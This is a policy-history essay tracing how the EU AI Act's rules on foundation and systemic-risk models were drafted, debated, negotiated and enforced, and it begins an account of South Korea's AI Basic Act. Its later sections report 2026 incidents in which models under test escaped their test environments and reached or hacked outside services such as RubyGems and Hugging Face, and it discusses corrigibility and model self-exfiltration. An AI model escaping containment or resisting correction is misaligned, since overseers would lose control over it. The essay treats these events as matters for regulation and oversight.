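On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on every developer of a foundation model, then the term for an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. Two months earlier, its leading members on the subject had replied to the pause letter, agreeing that powerful AI needed political attention but calling some of the letter's statements alarmist. The text they later wrote did more to address the concerns in the letter than their reply suggests. It required developers to look for dangers before release and to build models that people can correct. But these duties were justified largely on grounds of fairness between large and small companies, and members spent much of the final debate on facial recognition.

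### A law about uses

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate the final text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the proposal sorted AI by level of risk, banned a few uses and set strict rules for high-risk ones.

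This scheme classified systems mainly by their intended purpose, so it had the same trouble with general-purpose models as the later Australian and Canadian proposals. A large language model has no such purpose until a company turns it into a product. The scheme then placed the duties on that company, even if it did not know what text the model was trained on or how the developer had tested it.

The Commission had barely mentioned such models. Its text, printed beside Parliament's amendments in European Parliament (2024), lists "pre-trained models" among the components whose suppliers should "cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that use them. The Commission also defined foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose, so the definition could not cover a model without an intended purpose.

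### The rapporteurs change course

Parliament gave the bill to two committees, with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteurs. They presented a joint draft (European Parliament, 2022) on 20 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. According to Open Future, a European think tank, the draft contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the committees had about 3,000 amendments to consider by the end of June.

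After ChatGPT appeared, the rapporteurs first tried to fit it into the existing scheme. On 6 February 2023 they circulated a list of high-risk uses that included AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human work, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*. This was the wrong criterion because it ignored how dangerous the text was. Instructions for making a nerve agent would have escaped the high-risk label if they were obviously machine-written, even though a chatbot's thank-you note would have received it if it could pass as human work.

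The rapporteurs then wrote separate duties for the models themselves. A draft of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), already contains most of what became Article 28b. In the June debate, Tudorache told colleagues that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm" (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). The rapporteurs were already addressing ChatGPT in February, so the pause letter of 22 March cannot have started that work, though it may have influenced what they wrote in the following weeks.

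### Lobbying from both sides

The campaign to regulate general-purpose AI began before ChatGPT was released. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, argued for it in a 2022 paper. It wanted the developers of these systems to have duties, not only the smaller companies that build on them.

People who gave little weight to extinction risk also wanted the EU to regulate foundation models. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that prominent AI experts had called on the EU to widen the act shortly before the members published their own letter. The AI Now Institute in New York organised one such appeal that April. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had criticised the pause letter for distracting from present harms, supported it. A member could therefore vote to regulate foundation models because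 of concerns about bias, market power or catastrophe, and the vote alone would not show which concern was the reason.

The industry opposed such rules. In September 2022, OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. On 24 May 2023, after the committees had voted on the new duties, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the remark two days later, and by the end of the month he had signed the statement on extinction. Someone can fear future models and still think a particular law is badly drafted, but Altman's objection to the act did not make his warning more persuasive in Brussels.

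The companies did not keep their models out of the law, but they got part of what they wanted. Under Parliament's text, the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had negotiated for her group, told the chamber that members had chosen quality standards over bans or a high-risk label. The February list shows that the rapporteurs had considered something closer to that label.

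Committee hearings seem to have mattered less for the warnings about catastrophe. Parliament had run a special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, chaired by Tudorache, and several members credited it with preparing them for the bill. But the members who raised catastrophe in the June debate cited open letters, a survey and the public remarks of famous people, and none cited a witness.

### What members accepted and what they called alarmist

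Twelve members published their reply to the pause letter on 17 April. They included both rapporteurs, most of the members following the bill for other groups, and two who had drafted opinions for other committees. They came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), Tudorache, Benifei and their colleagues wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that the rapid evolution of powerful AI required "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, since the letter's main demand was a six-month halt.

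The members did not say which statements they found alarmist. They may have meant the pause letter's warning, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" people. But Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*. A member who found the forecast alarmist doubted the danger, while one who objected only to the pause might have accepted the danger and wanted a different remedy. The wording allowed both views, which may well be why twelve people from five groups signed.

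The members warned that inaction could "widen the gap between the development of AI and our ability to steer it", and they asked companies to "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building. They did not mention extinction, weapons or AGI.

They also promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act, which they could safely do because the latest draft was three days old. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a world summit on very powerful AI. The British government eventually hosted the summit at Bletchley Park that November.

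### Article 28b

*EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, described the new obligations as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and the Council's versions. Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers had to comply before putting a model on the market or into service, whether customers bought it on its own, used it online, received it inside another product or downloaded it for free. Parliament exempted many other open-source components from the act, but not foundation models. Six months later, Jérémie Harris asked Canada's legislators to close the same open-source gap.

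The duty most closely related to the warnings required developers to identify, reduce and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to do this before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as involving independent experts. After development, they had to document any risks they could not mitigate.

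Developers could use only datasets under proper governance, which meant checking the sources for suitability and bias. They also had to design the model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life cycle. They would demonstrate this through evaluations, documented analysis and extensive testing.

Developers also had to use technical standards to cut energy use and waste, once those standards existed, and build models so that their energy consumption could be measured and logged. They had to write documentation and instructions to help their business customers comply, keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Under the April draft, the database entry would have included the computing power and training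 time, test results, and an explanation of why any remaining risk could not be reduced.

Developers of models for generative AI also had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

A comparison of the April draft with the adopted article shows how priorities changed in two months:

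| Subject | Draft of 14 April | Adopted on 14 June |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | Required | Given as an example of a suitable method |
| Energy and resources | No duty | Reduce use and allow measurement |
| Business customers | Check their identity and sample what they do with the model | No such check in Article 28b |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority | No such duty in Article 28b |
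| Copyrighted training data | Document and disclose its use | Publish a detailed summary |

The customer checks were the most specific measure against misuse in either version. A developer would have collected a copy of each business customer's identity document and a promise to obey the law, then reviewed random samples of how customers used the model. The checks might have exposed a front company, but they would have done little to stop misuse by an individual using a chatbot and nothing to stop misuse by someone who had downloaded the model.

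Lobbying may explain why members softened the requirement for independent experts, but they also acknowledged in the text that expertise in assessing these models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. If there were too few experts, a strict requirement to use them could have held up every release or led to many poor audits.

### Would it have covered weapons or loss of control?

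On a plain reading, Article 28b covered the misuse of models to make weapons. A biological attack is a harm to health and safety, and by 2023 the risk was reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 that March described how outside experts had tested whether the model could help people make dangerous weapons. The rule on unlawful output would also have helped, because EU law already treats instructions for making weapons for a terrorist attack as terrorist content.

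The article also used the word "corrigibility", which legislators rarely use. It comes from AI safety research, where it means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose head later testified in Canada, had helped to popularise the term. Corrigibility, predictability and interpretability are all properties that someone worried about loss of control would want in a model. Someone who knew the AI safety literature had probably influenced the drafting. The April draft cites numbered amendments as the origin of several other clauses but not this one, so it doesn't show whether the word came from a particular adviser or campaign.

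Article 28b named neither danger, however, and this would have mattered because developers would have tested for the risks they expected regulators to ask about. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* illustrated the duty to identify risks with the language bias that comes from training on mostly English websites. This is a fair example, but a company could have examined that risk thoroughly without having a biologist test the model. Article 28b also left others to define "appropriate" levels of safety and corrigibility.

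The position was weakest where testing found a danger that nobody could remove. Article 28b required the developer to document the danger but did not forbid releasing the model. Parliament was stricter with organisations that use high-risk systems, which had to refrain from using a system if they could not produce a detailed plan to mitigate the risks to people's rights. A hospital without such a plan, for example, could have had to give up a diagnostic tool built on a foundation model.

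Parliament also exempted research, testing and development before a system reached the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The text required developers to consider risks throughout development, but they did not have to comply until release. A company that lost control of a model in a laboratory in California, or had it stolen before launch, would not have breached Article 28b.

The members had written in April about "very powerful" AI, but the article made no distinction by power. Suppose a university trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, that takes:

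6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

One A100 chip can do that in less than a week. Llama 3.1, which Meta released the following year, took over 300,000 times as much computation. The text did not define "at scale", but if the university's model counted as trained that way, the university would have had the same duties. Regulators could have accepted less testing as "appropriate" for a small model, though a small developer could not have counted on that.

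Parliament's text defines "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", but it gives no number. In the April draft, a new European AI Office was to set the number, keep a record of such runs and report on them every year. Governments would have learned who was training the largest models, but those developers would have had no added duties. One advantage of covering every model was that the rules would also have applied to small models that were dangerous because of their training data or because they had learned from a larger model's output.

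In its text, Parliament justified Article 28b mainly by the position of companies that build on a model they do not control, the resulting "power imbalance", and the need to share responsibility fairly. It also cited the uncertain future of foundation models and their "unexpected impact". The main argument would hold even if these models posed no catastrophic risk.

### The debate of 13 June

Two weeks after the extinction statement, Benifei opened the plenary debate by distancing the bill from such warnings. He said the world was hearing alarms about sentient algorithms wiping out humanity, often from the same big technology companies that feared what they had created. He said Europe had meanwhile worked on a response to risks that already exist rather than futuristic ones.

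Some members did raise loss of control. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, summarised the pause letter and said that companies were deploying digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could fully control. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, supported the bill but said a doubt remained about AI developing out of control. Neither asked whether Article 28b would address the problem, though its corrigibility requirement was clearly relevant.

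Alexandra Geese, a German Green, came closest to citing catastrophe as a reason to vote for the text. She said that half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of human extinction at 10%, and asked who would board a plane with such odds of crashing. She argued that aviation has safety rules for this reason and that AI needed them too. The survey was weaker evidence than she suggested, since only about one in six of the researchers invited had replied. She then discussed disinformation in much more detail.

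Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, quoted Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threat from AI, but argued that people had invented nuclear weapons and genocide without AI's help. He said the law was therefore right to focus on the intended use of the technology rather than the technology itself. Article 28b, however, regulated foundation models themselves, because they have no single intended use.

Philippe Olivier, a French far-right member, gave the debate's only AGI timeline. He said specialists expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045. He named no source, though the dates match the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. Olivier used them to argue that Europe had fallen behind and was becoming a digital colony. Nobody disputed the dates or asked what they implied for the law, which Thierry Breton,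 the internal market commissioner, had just said would not apply until 2026.

Others thought there was already too much fear. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had signed the April letter, complained of proposals driven by fear and asked how Europe could catch up with the leaders in AI. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, compared AI to a hammer, which can hit a finger but is still used to build houses. The comparison suits most software but does not address the pause letter's concern about losing control of AI.

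No speaker suggested that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Clare Daly of the Left spoke about AI in the war in Ukraine, and others mentioned military risks in general. Speakers disagreed most over whether police could scan faces in public places in real time, for example to find missing children or prevent terrorist attacks. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* described this as the issue that divided the political groups.

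### The votes

The two committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. In a separate vote that day, members confirmed the ban on biometric identification by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe. The committees' report reached the full Parliament on 22 May, and the plenary approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

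Tudorache told the chamber that the groups had reached "overwhelming consensus" on the rules for foundation models, which helps to explain why so few speakers discussed them in detail. The consensus also meant that nobody had to explain in public what corrigibility was, or what a developer should do about a danger it could not remove.

On catastrophic risk, the European Parliament passed the first two of the five tests, because it heard the warnings and some of its members took them up in debate. It failed the third because no official text set the warnings out. Article 28b arguably meets the fourth, because the rapporteurs had promised rules for foundation models in a letter responding to a warning about powerful AI, and those rules could have covered both weapons and loss of control. The case is weaker than the one for Senator Pocock's recommendation in Australia, since Pocock quoted a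 witness as his reason, while Benifei told the chamber that the bill was about other risks. On AGI timelines, Parliament passed only the first test.

The vote gave Parliament's negotiators a mandate but did not make law. Talks with the Council and the Commission began that evening, according to Agence Europe.

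## How the final EU AI Act came to regulate systemic risk

The final AI Act sets stricter requirements for the few most powerful models than Parliament's June 2023 text did, and looser ones for all the others. It also lists chemical and biological weapons and problems of control, which Parliament's text left out. The two-tier structure came from the Commission and from Spain, which was chairing the Council, and the drafters copied the list of dangers almost word for word from international texts, so Parliament was not the main source of either change.

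### Three governments against the two tiers

Article 28b of Parliament's text gave every developer of a foundation model the same duties. The Council's position covered general-purpose systems only if customers might use them for high-risk purposes. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency worked on a graduated scheme between the two. All developers would have to document their models, but only those with the most capable models would have to test them for serious dangers. This would let Parliament keep some duties for every model, and governments could tell their start-ups that the expensive duties were for companies like OpenAI.

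According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy opposed the scheme in November and called for self-regulation through a code of conduct, under pressure from their own AI companies. TechInformed reported that the three governments insisted in a joint paper that the act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lay in how people applied it. They also opposed "un-tested norms".

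They called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish data sheets listing each model's technical information, intended uses and bias study results, and a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no penalties at first. A developer could therefore have met its obligations in full by publishing an accurate data sheet, even if its model helped people make weapons.

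The companies most often linked to the paper were Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Both built foundation models and presented themselves as Europe's answer to the American laboratories. Mistral also had political connections through its adviser Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

The stricter tier, as negotiators eventually drew it, would not have touched the model Mistral had released by then, which had about 7 billion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model of that size reaches 10²⁵ operations only after processing this many tokens:

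10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴

That is 240 trillion tokens, about 15 times what Meta later used for Llama 3.1. Mistral must have objected to the principle, or to what the rules would mean for the models it hoped to build. In February 2024, after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Some members of Parliament felt misled because they had heard for months that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American companies.

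### Letters and a deal

People outside the talks wrote letters on both sides. In June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would harm Europe's competitiveness. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, also signed their letter. In November, 32 digital trade associations asked negotiators to regulate foundation models lightly. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an act without rules for these models would be "a historic failure".

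Supporters of rules for AI models could still use Parliament's argument about fairness to the smaller companies that build on these models. That argument did not depend on claims about catastrophic risk. The three governments wanted to protect European start-ups, but far more of these start-ups build on other companies' models than train their own.

The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the regulation overall. Negotiators reached a deal in a session from 6 to 8 December. Parliament got binding duties on model developers, and the three governments got a lower tier with light obligations and a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. President Macron criticised the deal within days, but France did not block it. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions,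 and the act entered into force on 1 August.

### Which models count

The act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the products that companies build on the models.

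This is a relative standard, which suits a law about the frontier but fits some dangers badly. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, it remains just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. The drafters added a fixed number, which also saves regulators from having to rank every model. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces the wording of Article 51. Together with the article that follows it, the procedure is this:

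1. The developer estimates the model's training compute. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
3. The developer may argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

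The Commission's criteria for such a designation include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the compute, according to SpringLex's *Annex XIII*. The Commission also considers what the model can do, how autonomously it works, how many people use it, and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to it. This route matters because a small model can inherit dangerous abilities from a larger one while staying far below the threshold.

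When negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but had not done so by late 2026.

### What their developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

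- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, without undue delay
- protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, against theft and attack

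Fortune (2025) noted that developers must also report their evaluation results to the AI Office. They do not need a licence, and the law sets no level of risk above which they must stop. But the Commission can order them to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Parliament's text, a developer that could not remove a danger it found only had to document it.

### The recital on weapons and control

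Weapons are among the dangers described in recital 110, but none of these duties mentions them. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a European law's articles. They create no duties, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the duties in the articles.

The recital lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in particular from models that lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, bias, disinformation, threats to privacy, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

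The drafters attributed these concerns to "international approaches". The phrase about control is in the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, and most of the rest follows the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. That code borrowed heavily from promises that seven American companies had made to the White House in July. France, Germany and Italy had cited the same G7 process as a basis for self-regulation.

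The recital appeared after a warning and uses nearly the same words, so the evidence for a link does not rest on timing alone. The similarity shows that the warnings, at least in their final wording, reached European law through summits and company promises. The debate in Parliament may also have contributed, because without Article 28b there might have been no model rules to attach the recital to.

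| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final act | Main source of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Every foundation model developer, equally | All developers lightly, systemic-risk models strictly | Parliament for the duties, Spain and the Commission for the tiers |
| Finding the largest models | Monitoring of "large training runs", no number | Presumption at 10²⁵, plus designation | Compromise texts of late 2023 |
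| Weapons and control | Not named | Named in recital 110 | G7 code and Bletchley Declaration |
| Corrigibility and interpretability | Required at "appropriate levels" | No such duty | Parliament's wording lost |
| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Report to the AI Office | Final talks, reviving an idea from Parliament's April draft |
| Energy | Reduce use and allow measurement | Document consumption | Parliament, weakened |
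| Copyrighted training data | Publish a summary | Publish a summary of all training content | Parliament |
| Showing compliance | Evaluations and documentation | Code of practice, or other adequate means | The three governments and the Commission |

The oddest of these changes is the loss of corrigibility, Parliament's requirement that people be able to correct models. Parliament had not named the danger that makes correction important. The final act does name it, but leaves developers to decide how to address it.

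### Writing the code

The Code of Practice was meant to list the systemic risks and describe an adequate assessment, because a duty to "assess and mitigate" those risks means little without such detail. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, with comments from hundreds of companies and organisations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of catastrophic AI risk, chaired the drafting group on technical ways to reduce risk.

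The third draft of the code of practice, released in March 2025, required companies to assess a short list of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but made assessment of most risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. People who had negotiated the act objected in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the three-way deal of December 2023. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of Parliament signed, all of whom had led or followed the bill for their groups. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the minister who had negotiated for the Council also signed, and that the signatories objected to the draft's ranking of some systemic risks above others.

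The negotiators' complaint was nearly the opposite of the one made by campaigners in Australia and Canada. They thought the code was about to focus on catastrophic risks and drop the harms that had occupied most of Parliament's debate. The act supported their position, since its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights. But there was also a case for ranking catastrophic risks first, because tests for help with biological weapons are easier to specify than tests for damage to democracy, and few companies would assess either well if they had to assess everything. After meeting the AI Office about the letter, Benifei told Fortune that there was "space for improvement".

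The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, so the negotiators won back part of what they had asked for. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's group monitoring the act, said the drafters had struck a balance despite heavy lobbying and geopolitical pressure (CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*). They called the code a compromise and worried about how the Commission would apply it (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*).

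The code is far more specific than the act. A signatory must tell the AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, signatories also estimate when their models might exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. These forecasts cover dangerous abilities, and a company need not say when it expects AGI. They are still the closest EU rules come to covering timelines, which neither Parliament's text nor the final act mentions.

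OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

### From duties to enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU thereby met the last of the five tests for catastrophic risk. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU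 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A week earlier, the EU had amended the act. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital laws, and companies had lobbied hard for delays. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It does not change the definition of systemic risk, the 10²⁵ threshold, the four duties or their starting dates.

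The amendments affect these models in smaller ways. The Commission can no longer adopt a formal legal act giving a code of practice general validity across the EU. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and companies can rely on that assessment. The AI Office also becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so the same officials can examine a chatbot and the model inside it. For those systems, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties.

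The Commission designed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, and negotiators nearly dropped the rules on models in 2023. But by late 2026 the rules on models were in force, while most of the rules on high-risk uses had not yet taken effect.

Staffing may be the main limit on enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. The think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

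The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president who had received the negotiators' letter, said the Commission wanted to know how laboratories stop people or an AI from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

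### Models that escape before release

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had got into the computer systems of outside organisations. No customer had yet applied these models, which is hard to reconcile with the three governments' claim in 2023 that the risks lie in the application. The incidents also raised the question of whether the act covers a model that is not on the market.

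The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and reduce risks such as loss of control from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that stem from development, and a developer may also have to notify the Commission before training ends. However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market, and that experts have reached no consensus on whether these duties apply before release.

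The Commission's reading is sensible for a model that later goes on sale, since the developer is responsible for the model's whole history. The reading is much weaker for a model that a company tests but never releases, and a laboratory might withhold its most dangerous model because of that danger.

Officials have talked as though the powers are sufficient. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Benifei had opened Parliament's debate in 2023 by contrasting the bill with alarms about algorithms wiping out humanity. He later told Soares that the AI Office needed the backing and expertise "to act immediately" against dangerous models.

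In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

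Incident reporting has been inconsistent. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident in May, in which its models left their test environment and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It defines a serious incident by actual harm, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concluded that OpenAI had to report a later incident, in which its agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that future ones might not qualify. The incidents regulators would most want to hear about, in which a model escapes but does no damage, may therefore go unreported.

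## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risks of those models. Press reports of the main hearing and a later committee debate mention no warning about weapons, loss of control or AGI. The parties argued about whether the law should promote the industry or restrain it. Canada's legislators, by contrast, heard warnings of catastrophe at length but passed no such law.

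### Permit first, regulate later

On 14 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter, a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved an AI bill based on "permit first, regulate later". Companies could launch AI products by default, and the government would restrict them only afterwards. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, write that the subcommittee's minutes show no substantial debate on the key issues. Some of them work for groups that campaigned against the bill, so their account, though detailed, presents one side.

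The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected on 21 August 2023. It asked the Speaker to remove the principle and add rules against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which according to Chang and colleagues effectively controlled the bill's content, dropped the principle but changed little else. It told companies in a closed meeting that it had "minimally incorporated" the critics' views.

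The ministry then used the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 to push for the bill to pass. This was an odd choice, because the summit was partly about severe risks and, according to the campaigners, the bill did little to control them. The bill lapsed on 29 May, a week after the summit, when the Assembly's term ended.

### One hearing and nineteen bills

Members of the new Assembly began filing AI bills at once. Every member of the ruling People Power Party signed Jeong Jeom-sik's bill, which resembled the lapsed bill but left out its most disputed clause. The Assembly eventually had 19 bills to merge. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the act's passage, counts five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint ones.

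The science committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the ruling party stressed promotion while the opposition Democratic Party put more weight on safety rules. The article reports on three witnesses:

- Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG's AI research institute, wanted a minimal set of standards that legislators could amend as society learned more.
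- Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, wanted effective enforcement.
- Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the act to set only basic principles, with separate rules for each sector.

The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, urged members to combine the bills. Deepfakes are the only specific misuse of AI in the article. It doesn't mention weapons or AGI, but someone at the hearing may have, since a short news report leaves out most of what is said.

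Legislators in Seoul who wanted Korean expertise on catastrophic AI risk could have found some. That year the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, surveyed Korean experts on AGI to compare their views with those of foreign experts. 정 (2024) describes the questionnaire in *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*. It included questions about the greatest threat to humanity's survival and about practices such as testing for dangerous abilities, registering large training runs in advance and pausing the training of dangerous models.

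### Martial law and a defence exemption

After the hearing, the science committee settled the merged text in only two subcommittee meetings. Between those meetings and the final vote, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly soon impeached him.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* records three disputes, including one over the clause that exempts AI for defence or national security. Chang and colleagues say the National Intelligence Service had asked for this exemption. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, attacked it, pointing out that someone had tracked legislators' locations during what he called the insurrection and asking whether AI could be used in this way. He also wanted the act to class defence AI as high-impact. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered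 that separate laws could deal with defence later.

Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected that the merged bill gave the ministry a power to investigate companies, which the original bills had not included. An official from the culture ministry asked for a requirement to disclose training data, which Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called unacceptable.

None of this concerned the clause on very large models. Kim Yong-min raised a serious danger, that a government might use AI against its own legislature, and he had recent reason to worry about it. But his question was about how the state uses AI and did not involve more capable models.

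The Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024 with support from both main parties. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later.

### Two kinds of regulated AI

The act regulates some AI because of where people use it and some because of how much computation went into training it. (It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, whatever the size of the model.)

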